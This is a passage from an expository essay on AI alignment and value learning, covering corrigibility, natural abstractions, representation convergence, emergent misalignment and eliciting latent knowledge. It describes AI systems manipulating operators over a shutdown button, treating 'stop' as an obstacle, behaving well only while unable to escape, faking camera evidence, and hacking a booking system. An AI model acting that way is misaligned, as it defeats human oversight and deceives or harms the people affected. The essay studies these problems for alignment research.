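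When Joe Carlsmith gave a talk on the essay in December 2025, a questioner raised a version of this objection. The questioner suggested that image classifiers cope with unfamiliar pictures because they don't search, and that even two people who agree about ordinary cases would disagree about the strange options that a thorough search turns up. Carlsmith agreed that search was a reason for concern, but doubted that it would affect a filter on actions as severely as it would a goal. In a footnote to the essay, he also concedes that a slightly wrong concept is a problem if safety depends on that concept to hold back some other optimisation. This applies to the money-making AI, whose safety depends on a learned concept to restrain its pursuit of money.

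His best answer is to limit the AI's options as well as its motives. If only ten profitable dishonest plans were available, and the filter had an independent 1% chance of missing each one, the chance that none got through would be 0.99^10, or about 90%. With 1,000 plans it would be about 1 in 23,000. How alien a concept people can tolerate therefore depends on how many dangerous options the system has. An AI might also seize power without lying, so even a perfectly human concept of honesty would not remove the problem.

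Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI would have to learn corrigibility, just as it would have to learn values. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints parts of the book's supplement, warns that training would probably produce "brittle proxies for corrigibility" that look good in tests but go wrong in a more capable system. A capable problem-solver finds ways around obstacles, including people who want to correct it.

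MIRI's researchers found corrigibility hard even to define. They tried to describe an AI that switches goals when someone presses a button. Let U1 score how well it follows instructions and U2 how cleanly it shuts down. If the AI maximises U1 until someone presses the button, it has a reason to prevent the press. Suppose it instead maximises V, which equals U1 if nobody ever presses the button and U2 if somebody does. An AI that expects 8 from U1 and 10 from U2 will try to get someone to press it, perhaps by frightening them. Rescaling U2 so that both give 8 removes the incentive, but if a setback then reduces the expected U1 to 6, the AI will again prefer a press. Workshops with several mathematicians produced no good solution.

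Carlsmith thinks such puzzles arise from assuming that an agent maximises one consistent utility function over time. An AI that checks whether each action follows its instructions does not do this. But a commenter on his essay replies that training for difficult tasks mainly rewards results, so the AI may still treat the operator's "stop" as an obstacle in its strongest reasoning.

The two sides also disagree about what good behaviour in tests shows. Carlsmith argued in November 2025 that anyone who counts bad incidents as evidence that alignment is hard should count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easier. He added that the picture could change fast. The same comment objects that an AI that aims to maximise its reward would also behave well while it could not escape. If a trustworthy AI passes 99% of tests and an untrustworthy one passes 90%, a pass multiplies the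 odds of trustworthiness by only 1.1. Many passes would be strong evidence if the tests were independent, but every test that gives the AI no real chance of taking over has the same weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such tests to making a colleague mock dictator of a town to find out how he would run the country.

Carlsmith replies that the change from testing to use need not be so drastic. Developers could first test an AI at a fixed level of ability and only then give it more options. They could also check a random sample of its work, so that it could not tell supervised cases from unsupervised ones. These precautions would help only if developers have time for them and can judge the work correctly.

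The argument for human-like generalisation therefore still holds for a system that maximises a learned concept over a wide range of options. Carlsmith is right that a system can depart from human concepts to some extent if it only screens a limited set of options, though nobody knows how far. But he also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives, and he wants AIs of intermediate ability to help find an alternative.

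In Robert Wilbin's summary, Max Harms, who also works at MIRI, thinks the only safe design is an AI that has no values of its own and defers entirely to its operators. He expects any wider preferences, even good ones, to become distorted as the AI improves itself. With this design, only the concept of deference would need to generalise properly, instead of a whole set of human values. The comment on Carlsmith's essay favours a similar goal, partly because an AI that roughly wanted to keep its operators in control might help them correct its remaining flaws.

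### Disagreement and pressure

Human-like generalisation is an unclear standard if humans generalise differently from one another. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that humanity includes sociopaths and sadists and has a poor moral record. They add that developers who aim at "human preferences" would probably need a way to combine people's differing preferences.

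Many disagreements are less serious than this suggests. Two nurses may disagree about whether a resident dozing after lunch is content, but both would reject the injections that fix residents' faces in a smile. A learner whose verdicts stay within the range of the nurses' generalises as humans do, even if it matches neither nurse exactly. Where the range is wide, the learner could treat the question as open.

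Disagreement between people matters more when a system maximises. Carlsmith notes that the usual reasons for thinking that value is fragile also apply to differences between humans. If a slight error in values ruins the future under strong enough optimisation, then an AI that had learned Bob's values perfectly might ruin it for Sally, so human-like generalisation would not make such a system safe for everyone.

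People also extend concepts badly when they are tired, frightened or in a hurry. At the end of a double shift, a nurse might call a resident content because he has stopped asking for help. A learner that predicts what nurses will say would reproduce her mistake. Defenders of human-like generalisation avoid this problem by appealing to what people would say on reflection. The nurse would probably change her mind after a night's sleep, or on finding out that the resident had given up asking. But most training data consist of quick verdicts. To get slower ones, developers would have to pay raters for more time, for example to discuss a case and return to it later. Even then, reflection doesn't always improve a verdict, because people can also use it to find excuses.

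### Values with a suspect origin

Careful reflection still starts from people's existing values, and Dale and Saad ask what follows if natural selection gave people those values for reasons unconnected with moral truth. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to an evolutionary debunking argument, people's values are unjustified in the same way, because natural selection shaped them and does not track moral truth.

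Some of these arguments are local and cast doubt on particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for one's own species. Global arguments cast doubt on all moral values. Either kind is a problem for the claim that what people want in new cases depends on how they would extend their concepts. If some moral truths do not depend on human attitudes, a value learner could extend human concepts perfectly and still pursue the wrong things.

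One reply, which Sharon Street defends, is that moral truths depend on human attitudes, so there are no independent truths for evolution to have led people away from. Dale and Saad show that this protects moral beliefs only partly. Suppose that what is right is whatever people would accept after reflecting with full information, and that someone believes it is always wrong to waste food. If learning how that belief evolved would lead people to give it up, evidence about its evolution counts against the belief even on this theory.

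Global arguments also don't give the AI a better target to learn. Telling it to follow the true moral theory relies on a value judgement, which the argument debunks along with the rest. Global arguments don't favour alien concepts either, since there is no obvious reason why training on reward should track moral truth better than evolution did. Local arguments are more useful to a value learner, because they may identify particular human values that people would want to correct. The size of the error matters too. Dale and Saad allow that human values might be slightly off, because they use categories that only approximate the moral ones, and that an AI with those values could still produce tolerable results.

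An AI that responded to debunking arguments could generalise badly from them. Dale and Saad imagine training an AI to accept arguments against favouring one's own species. The AI might then also stop giving special importance to friends and family, because that has tribal origins too. To avoid this, it would have to identify other debunked biases as people would on reflection, but experts disagree about which debunking arguments succeed. Accepting a bad argument could make a safe AI dangerous, a risk that sound arguments do not offset, since they would not make a dangerous AI safe. Dale and Saad therefore recommend that AIs err towards changing their values too little and let humans correct them.

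Dale and Saad also propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of the members agreed. To test it, researchers might invent evidence that the belief that premature death is bad has an origin that discredits it. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person does not exist. If the rules require unanimity, one vote against is enough to pass the test. Three members who each had a 5% chance of accepting the argument would all accept it about once in 8,000 tries if their errors were independent. If they had learned the same mistaken concept from similar training, it could happen almost once in 20. The proposal also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which Dale and Saad acknowledge is false in some settings, such as driving on a motorway.

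## Whether learned models come to share human concepts

AIs trained in similar ways might share their mistakes, but they might also share sound concepts with one another and with people. Many concepts can fit the same examples, but a learner may be more likely to learn some than others. If the structure of the world leads all learners, including people, to the same few concepts, alien concepts should be much rarer than one would expect from the number of possible ones.

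### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The best-known version of this idea comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who describes abstraction as picking out the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, each with its own position and speed, but someone who wants to know whether the air will melt butter across the room needs little more than its temperature. Constant collisions between the molecules scramble the other details before they can affect anything at a distance.

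According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of the information that carries over from one place to another, and a wide range of minds and learning systems converge on roughly the same ones. For example, a learner with limited memory cannot track every molecule of air, so it does best to keep the few numbers that carry over. The physics of the air, not the learner, determines which numbers those are.

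Children's speed at learning words gives the hypothesis some support. Suppose a child's view of a scene contains a million bits, and a word could mean any yes-or-no function of those bits. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions, so the child would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples to single one out, yet real children often need only a few. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, an essay on how words can mean the same thing to different minds, concludes that the possible meanings must be a tiny subset of these functions. But children's speed doesn't show how much of the narrowing comes from the world and how much from having a human brain.

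### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a condition under which one learner's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. They consider two observations, X1 and X2, and a latent variable Λ, which a learner infers but doesn't observe. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know Λ, X1 gives you no further information about X2.
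- Redundancy: you can work out Λ from X1 alone, and also from X2 alone.

Suppose the care home serves everyone either fish or soup, and X1 and X2 are two residents' trays after lunch. Each tray shows what the meal was and how much the resident left. People leave more of the fish, but once you know the meal, you can't learn anything about one resident's leftovers from the other's. The meal is then a natural latent, because you can identify it from either tray and it accounts for everything the trays have in common. "The meal, plus how much the first resident left" satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because the second tray doesn't show how much the first resident left.

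Alice and Bob are two learners who make the same predictions about the trays. Alice's latent is the meal, and Bob's can be any latent that satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must then be a function of Bob's. Given the value of Bob's latent, the trays are independent, so the meal as read from the first tray is independent of the meal as read from the second. But the two readings always agree, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Bob's latent therefore determines the meal, whatever else it contains.

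Natural latents are also the only ones that come with this guarantee. Bob could use the entire first tray as his latent, or the entire second tray, because either one trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's guarantee to cover every choice Bob might make, each tray by itself must determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

Exact natural latents are rare, but Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds approximately when there are small errors. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. Once one batch is known, the uncertainty about the other's majority averages about 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that someone who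 knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* describes running the same clustering program twice, from different starting points, on measurements of about 150 iris flowers. Each run's labels had an entropy of about 1.57 bits, close to that of three equally common groups, and knowing a flower's label in one run left about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label in the other. The runs agreed well, but they used the same algorithm and the same four measurements of the same flowers. A human and a neural network may not divide the world into the same observations, although the theorem assumes that they do.

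For value learning, the assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions matters more. On ordinary days a resident's face, voice and appetite might each reveal whether she is content, which would make contentment roughly a natural latent. A system that fixes her face in a smile destroys this redundancy, because her face and appetite then indicate different things. Alice and Bob agreed about ordinary days, but the theorem doesn't determine which signs either would rely on after the change. A translation that the theorem guarantees may also be too complicated for anyone to find. Natural latents therefore explain why two learners might share a concept in familiar situations, but a maximiser can still create unfamiliar ones.

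### Alignment by default

Wentworth applied the hypothesis to value learning in a 2020 essay, *Alignment By Default*. He imagined developers who first train a network to predict large amounts of unlabelled data, much of it about people. If human values are a natural abstraction, the network will form a concept of them because it helps with prediction. The developers then train the network on a modest number of labels for what people want, and the network may fit those labels most easily by using the concept it already has. He put the chance that this would work at about 10%.

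With too many labels, a network could learn a proxy instead of the human concept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nurses' labels match the residents' real contentment 95% of the time, and that the other 5% are predictable mistakes, such as those nurses make at the end of a double shift. A network that uses its concept of contentment will disagree with about 2 of 40 labels, too few to reveal a pattern. With 10,000 labels it will disagree with about 500, and a network that models what nurses write down will fit the labels clearly better because it also predicts the mistakes.

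Wentworth also doubted that a learner with enough computing power would use high-level concepts. A perfect simulation of every particle in the care home would predict the residents' behaviour better than any concept of contentment could. Values would be present in the simulation only as they are in a physical brain, with no single variable representing them. Similarly, a learner that can track individual molecules has less use for the concept of temperature than one that cannot.

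A network with more computing power than today's might switch to concepts that are more detailed than human ones but still far simpler than physics, so the worry applies even if no real system ever simulates people particle by particle. Nobody knows when this switch would start to happen. Developers could respond by not training for predictive accuracy alone. They could require a system to keep several different concepts that fit the data and to ask people about cases where those concepts give different results. The system would then share human concepts by design, so this would no longer be alignment by default.

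*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes what would happen if the hypothesis failed completely. An AI's internal ontology might be so foreign that a faithful translation of a human concept into its terms would be too long to fit inside the system. It would then be impossible to give such an AI human values.

### How natural are values?

Even if the hypothesis is true, it may apply to too many concepts. In *Take 4* of *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, a series of short posts, Steiner (2022) pointed out that people have many ways of talking about one another and use "human values" to refer to several different abstractions. Steiner added that if any of these is natural, nearly all of them may be, and they might even form a continuum. What a resident wants could be what she asks for, what makes her feel well, what she would choose if she knew more, or what she has cared about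 all her life. Each helps predict something about her, so a good model of people might contain them all.

This is a smaller problem than having no shared concepts. Picking one concept out of 1,000 candidates takes about ten yes-or-no labels, if each label rules out half of the remaining candidates. The hard part is finding situations where the candidates disagree and people are sure of the right answer.

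*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others, and that an AI will mostly use the most natural one. The post's guess, though, is that this would be a simpler summary of the values people would be happy for a powerful system to optimise, rather than those values themselves. A commenter objected that this sounds like the obstacle the post had set out to remove, and the objection seems right. If a simpler concept is close to the intended one and easier to learn, training will tend to find the simpler concept, and a maximiser will find cases where the two differ.

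Steiner argues in the next post that once a network has found one way to solve a problem, it may never learn a second, however natural, because the second would not improve its score.

The concepts a system forms also depend on its senses. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that, for any abstraction, some change to a system's senses would prevent the system from forming it. For example, a system without colour vision will not form the concept "blue". The hypothesis can account for this by adding that learners converge when they receive similar information. People who have never seen snow, for instance, would presumably form a concept of it after moving north.

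Values are harder to accommodate because their boundaries seem to depend on the people who hold them. Measuring air temperature requires no knowledge of humans, but if McDowell is right about cruelty, nobody can say which acts are cruel without understanding how people react to them. The concept of cruelty would then be very useful to an AI that has to predict human conversation, but useless to one that studied only stars and minerals. Values may therefore be natural for systems trained on human data even if they are not natural in general.

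Current systems fit that description, so the evidence from them looks encouraging. *Natural Categories Update* cites textual inversion, a technique that locates a new object or artistic style inside an image generator using only a few pictures, as a reason for more optimism. One commenter warned that a network trained on things people made will naturally divide them up as people do, and expected a system such as MuZero, which learned games by playing against itself, to be harder to understand. If so, human-like concepts might become rarer as systems run out of human examples to learn from.

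### Comparing human and machine similarity judgements

Psychologists often study concepts by showing people three objects and asking which is the odd one out. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, gave this task to people and to image models. They paired the two images whose representations in the model were most similar and took the remaining image as the model's answer. Some sets contained three broadly different things, others contained three things from a single category, and others tested the boundary between categories.

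The researchers also tried to make the models more human-like. They fitted a linear transformation of one large vision model's features to existing human judgements. They then used the resulting "teacher" model to answer a huge number of new odd-one-out questions and fine-tuned other models on its answers.

| Images compared | Models before | Models after | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
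| Broadly different things | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Things in one category | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Category boundary | up to 93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Guessing would score 33.3%. The models could score higher than individual people because the correct answer was whatever the majority chose, and any one person sometimes disagrees with the majority.

Before fine-tuning, the best models drew category boundaries roughly as people do, but the weakest did barely better than chance on broad comparisons. One model placed lizards near certain plants and fruits because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds, and moved them closer to other animals after fine-tuning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model trained on text as well as images, did at most slightly better than the stronger vision models did before fine-tuning. The original models also differed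 considerably from one another, and grew more alike as they became more like people.

These results count against a strong form of the hypothesis. "Animal" is a very strong candidate for a natural abstraction, yet ordinary training often failed to make it prominent. But the teacher scored 61.7% on the older set of human judgements, where the best possible score was about 66.7%. A linear transformation cannot add information about an image, so the human distinctions must already have been in the features before the transformation, with the wrong weights. Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that fine-tuning improved performance in 32 of 40 tests of classifying images from one example per class, so the human arrangement was useful for more than imitating people.

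Changde Du and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects from a language model and a model that also takes images. From these they derived 66 dimensions that predicted the models' choices, and people could interpret most of them, for example as relating to animals or food. This match with human concepts is less surprising because the models had learned from an enormous number of human descriptions of such objects. Everyday objects are also an easier case than contentment.

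Chen Shani and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared language models with classic psychological data on categories such as birds and furniture. The models' groupings broadly matched the human categories, but the models were much worse at reproducing the finer structure within a category, such as which birds people consider most typical. Shani and colleagues suggest that the models compress information more aggressively than people, who keep distinctions that look statistically wasteful but help them cope with varied situations.

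### Do different models converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if one learns from text and another from images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that concepts converge in practice. Several groups have since questioned the measurements.

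Huh and colleagues compared models mainly by their shared neighbours. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, their method finds the ten other pictures that a vision model represents as most similar, and the ten other captions that a language model represents as most similar to the picture's caption. The score is the share of the two lists that overlaps, averaged over all the pictures. Unrelated models would score 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Other measures, such as the widely used centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities at once.

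Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that large models can look similar by chance. Wider networks have higher CKA scores even when their representations are unrelated, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, recalculated the score many times, and took a threshold t that shuffled data rarely exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

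max(0, (s − t) / (1 − t)),

where s is the original score. If s = 0.40 and t = 0.30, the corrected score is only about 0.14.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models therefore matched vision models more closely on which things are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

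Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the agreement about neighbours extends much beyond broad categories. With only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may be other vehicles because nothing closer is available. With millions, the vision model can find cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. When the collection grew from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, the overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data did not show this drop. Agreement between vision and language models also improved with more capable language models, but this trend levelled off for recent ones.

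*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that part of the fall comes from the choice of ten neighbours. Ten out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, whereas ten out of 15 million are fewer than one in a million, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. Koepke and colleagues found that overlap stayed stable when they always counted the closest 1%. The two results are compatible because text and image models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

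Even the broad agreement between models may not come from what they learn about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.612 between trained language models and 0.864 between untrained models of the same kinds. It attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture and says that training partly undoes this similarity. CKA also gives high scores to unrelated representations in wide networks, so it may inflate both figures. A high score therefore does not by itself show that two models have learned the same facts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related objection that similar internal structures need not represent the same thing.

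Agreement about broad categories is useful for many purposes, such as finding the right region of a model to inspect, but it gives much less protection when a system maximises a concept. For example, almost any representation of residents' moods would place being at ease close to being mildly sedated. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reviews this literature and notes that the competing measures compare different things, so a rise in one cannot show whether models share a concept closely enough for a given use.

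### Having a concept and being guided by it

A model can have a human concept and act on a different one. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) present evidence of this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responded to programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model about other subjects. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave almost none. The fine-tuning data didn't mention such views.

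In a control experiment, the researchers kept the assistant's insecure code the same but changed the requests so that the user asked for it to teach a security class. The broad misalignment did not appear, so the code alone was not responsible for it. The model's behaviour seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's character. A person who read 6,000 examples of someone handing over dangerous code without mentioning the danger would also draw conclusions about the character of whoever wrote it.

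In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of this effect. They also found it in models trained to give bad advice in narrow areas such as health or car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active had responded most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a fine-tuned model reduced them. Wang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had selected a persona the model could already represent. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely undid the change.

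This gives some support to the view that models come to share human concepts. The model could have generalised from "write insecure code" to questions about philosophy and family life in many ways, and it did so by behaving like a villain, which people recognise at once. It also needed few examples, as *Alignment By Default* would predict for a concept that was already in place. The quick recovery suggests that a good character might be just as easy to select.

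But the original GPT-4o also had concepts of honesty and harm, and training on 6,000 programming examples stopped them from guiding many of its answers. The developers of a value learner could cause the same kind of failure without noticing. Suppose some of the nurses had carelessly ticked "content" for residents who were plainly distressed. A network that understood people well might learn from those labels to imitate a careless nurse, and give careless answers about medication too. The persona explanation also rests on a feature that researchers could name from the texts that activated it, so it is weak evidence about features people have no word for, as are the experiments on goal misgeneralisation.

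A recognisable persona also does not determine every detail of a model's behaviour. "Helpful assistant" is a broad category, like "animal", and these experiments tested it with questions and answers. None of them had a model search thousands of plans for the one that best fits its learned concept of helpfulness.

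## Modelling the world with humans in it

A system that predicts what people say and do has to represent a good deal about them, including some of what they care about. Developers could try to take human values from such a model instead of fitting a score to labels. This approach has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict an environment that contains people, using every kind of data available.
2. Find the parts of the model that represent those people and the concepts they use.
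3. Work out from those parts how the people evaluate situations, including ones they have never met.
4. Give that evaluation to a planner as its objective, and let the planner use the same model to predict the results of its actions.

In the care home, the model might learn from medical notes, meals, sleep, conversations and visits as well as the nurses' labels. Before giving anyone an injection that fixes their face in a smile, the system would predict how residents and nurses would judge the injections if they understood them.

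The extra data can distinguish between concepts that fit the labels equally well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a resident's contentment predicts with 80% accuracy whether she will finish a meal, and her smiling predicts it no better than a coin toss. If contentment predicts correctly for 16 of the next 20 meals, the evidence favours a model that represents contentment over one that represents only smiling by about 47 to 1.

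A model of people could also distinguish a nurse's considered judgement from the boxes she ticks carelessly at the end of a double shift. A network trained only to predict which boxes she ticks can do so without representing that difference.

To find the right parts of the model, developers need tools that inspect its internals. But even with perfect tools, it isn't obvious what to look for.

### Values about things nobody observes

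A nurse can see a resident's face, but what she cares about is whether the resident is content, which she has to infer. Wentworth describes the resulting difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He models a person as an ideal planner who chooses the action a with the highest expected utility,

E[u(X) | a],

where X stands for the latent variables in the person's own model of the world. Most human values depend on variables of this kind, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, and not on the light that reaches anyone's eyes. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. People also value the happiness of strangers they will never think about, since choosing an action only requires working out what that action would change.

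An AI that serves such a person could aim to raise either the person's estimate of u(X) or its true value. Wentworth's example of the first is an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. Suppose a mass killing appears in 30% of the sets of pictures from a world where the press reports it, and in none from a world where the press does not. People score a set 0 if it shows the killing and 10 otherwise. The world with the reported killing averages 7, while worlds with an unreported killing or no killing average 10. An AI that maximises these scores has a reason to suppress the news but no reason to prevent the killing.

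Aiming at the true value avoids this, but the AI then has to know what each variable refers to in the world. Some variables refer to nothing. If a person cares about the happiness of ghosts, no arrangement of the world makes any ghosts happy. The pointers problem is to specify which things in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means.

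An AI that plans with the person's model of the world will make that model's mistakes, but the AI's own more accurate model may not contain the variables that the person cares about. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't avoid this problem, because people would then have to predict the results themselves. Some actions might not fit into their models at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval farmer's.

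Many human concepts do seem to refer to something. Wentworth points out that even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees. If contentment is a natural abstraction, it should be easier to find in a machine's model than ghosts are.

The hard cases lie in between. Suppose a widow lays a place at the table for her husband's ghost, and the AI knows that there is no ghost. It could conclude that there is nothing for it to do, that she wants company at dinner, or that she wants people to remember him. No general method for matching variables between models can choose among these conclusions, because the answer depends on what she would want once she accepted that there was no ghost. Miles made a similar claim about how people revise their ontologies.

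### Questions about a guarded diamond

Developers could train the model to answer questions in ordinary language, so that they don't have to locate every human concept by hand. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows how this training could fail. The Alignment Research Center, where the three worked, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

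In their example, an AI controls a vault that protects a diamond. A predictor takes the camera's video so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge some of the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI searches for actions that lead to videos people would like. Many possible plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the video. The search may therefore settle on a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera.

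To predict the video after tampering, the predictor must represent the tampering internally. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

Training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's variables into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond. A "human simulator" predicts what a person who saw the video and the planned actions would believe, and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing it, then when asked whether the diamond is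 still there, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

The human simulator's concept of truth is alien by the three conditions used earlier. It fits the training answers, departs from the truth elsewhere, and gives a planner that relies on it an incentive to fake what the camera shows. Predictable mistakes in the training answers favour the simulator over the translator, because only the simulator reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this advantage, such as penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better, and rechecking the labels that influence the reporter most.

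Even perfect labels would not determine which reporter training produces. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this claim in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable. In their example, a system is trained on an engineer's verdicts to predict whether programs are correct. Even if every verdict in training is right, the system may learn to predict the engineer's verdict instead of the program's correctness, and the two differ when a program has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem covers any training method that has no preference among systems that earn the highest possible reward in training. Such a method may produce a system that simulates the evaluator even if the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training,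 every system that earns the highest reward simulates the evaluator.

The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible but not how likely it is, and its conclusion depends largely on the assumption that the method has no bias towards particular solutions. Real training is biased towards some solutions, such as ones that are easier to compute. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers use the same variables, which excludes the pointers problem.

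Christiano and colleagues looked for a way to favour the translator over the human simulator. The simulator has to carry out a person's whole chain of reasoning, so one idea is to penalise computation. But the computation the simulator needs depends on the size of the human's model, while the computation the translator needs may grow with the size of the predictor's. Suppose simulating a person takes a billion operations and translating takes one operation for each variable in the predictor. The translator then needs a thousandth of the simulator's computation if the predictor has a million variables, but 10,000 times as much if it has 10^13.

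Another idea is to penalise reporters that wait for the end of the predictor's calculation. The translator needs only the diamond's location, while the simulator also needs what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a robber makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and only later decides whether to steal the real one. Once he controls the camera, the simulator can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, so it can answer before the predictor has calculated whether the theft takes place. The translator has to wait for that calculation, so the penalty favours the wrong reporter.

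They found such a counterexample for every strategy they considered. But they were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any strategy that might fail in some conceivable system. The translator could still be the easier one to learn in most real systems.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that a reporter, the model that answers questions about what a predictor knows, would find honest translation hardest to learn if the predictor's concepts were very unlike human ones. It gives the example of an AI that makes long-range forecasts from "alien principles" of sociology that never refer to what any individual wants or believes. The AI could predict what people would say about their happiness, and the reporter could pass on those predictions without anyone having translated the principles into facts about happiness. The report describes models whose internal workings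 are too messy to count as abstractions at all as an even greater worry.

### Values and mistakes

The third step, working out how people evaluate situations, is difficult because people act on their values imperfectly. A learner has to decide which parts of their behaviour reflect what they want and which are mistakes. If Ben takes a tin of anchovies from a shop shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label.

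Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. They split an explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward into behaviour. Suppose a learner knows exactly what someone would do in every situation. It could explain all of this in at least three ways:

- The person plans perfectly, and the reward is 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else.
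- The person always chooses the worst action, and the reward is −1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else.
- The person acts from fixed habits that ignore the reward, which could be anything.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule these out. Each needs only a description of the behaviour and a short extra rule, so none is much more complicated than the simplest possible explanation. The true explanation is probably more complicated, because it has to describe the person's values and biases separately.

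Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a learner needs "normative assumptions" that it cannot get from observation. People make such assumptions about one another all the time. For example, they tend to treat an action as a mistake if the person quickly regrets it. Knowing how brains work might narrow the options further, but someone would still have to decide which processes in the brain count as values.

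An AI that learns values from human feedback can learn the wrong ones if it makes wrong assumptions about the people giving the feedback. In a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) describes someone who asks an AI to book a table at a full restaurant. The AI hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees only that there is a booking, and gives a thumbs up. In another example, people with an addiction reward a system that feeds it, though they would rather be free of it. A learner that treats feedback as an accurate guide to people's wishes will draw the wrong conclusion in both cases.

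Dragan recommends that a learner stay uncertain about the reward, so that it doesn't commit to an accidental pattern in the data. She adds that this does not help when the feedback is systematically biased. Suppose individual nurses' ratings of contentment vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, and all the nurses rate sedated residents 0.2 too high on average. After 10,000 independent ratings, the standard error is only 0.005. The learner will be almost certain of a value that is wrong by 0.2, which is 40 times the standard error.

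### A walker who overlooks a shortcut

One kind of mistake comes from the way people simplify. Mark Ho and colleagues (2022) proposed that people plan using a construal, a picture of the situation that leaves out details to save effort. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) applied this theory to inverse reinforcement learning. Its opening example is a pedestrian who stands in a bicycle lane without noticing it. An observer who assumed he knew about the lane might conclude that he wanted a bicycle to hit him.

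Let T be the real dynamics of a task, meaning the probabilities of what follows each action, and let T~ be the dynamics in the person's construal. Standard methods assume that the person plans with T and infer only the reward:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R).

Rane and colleagues infer the reward and the construal together:

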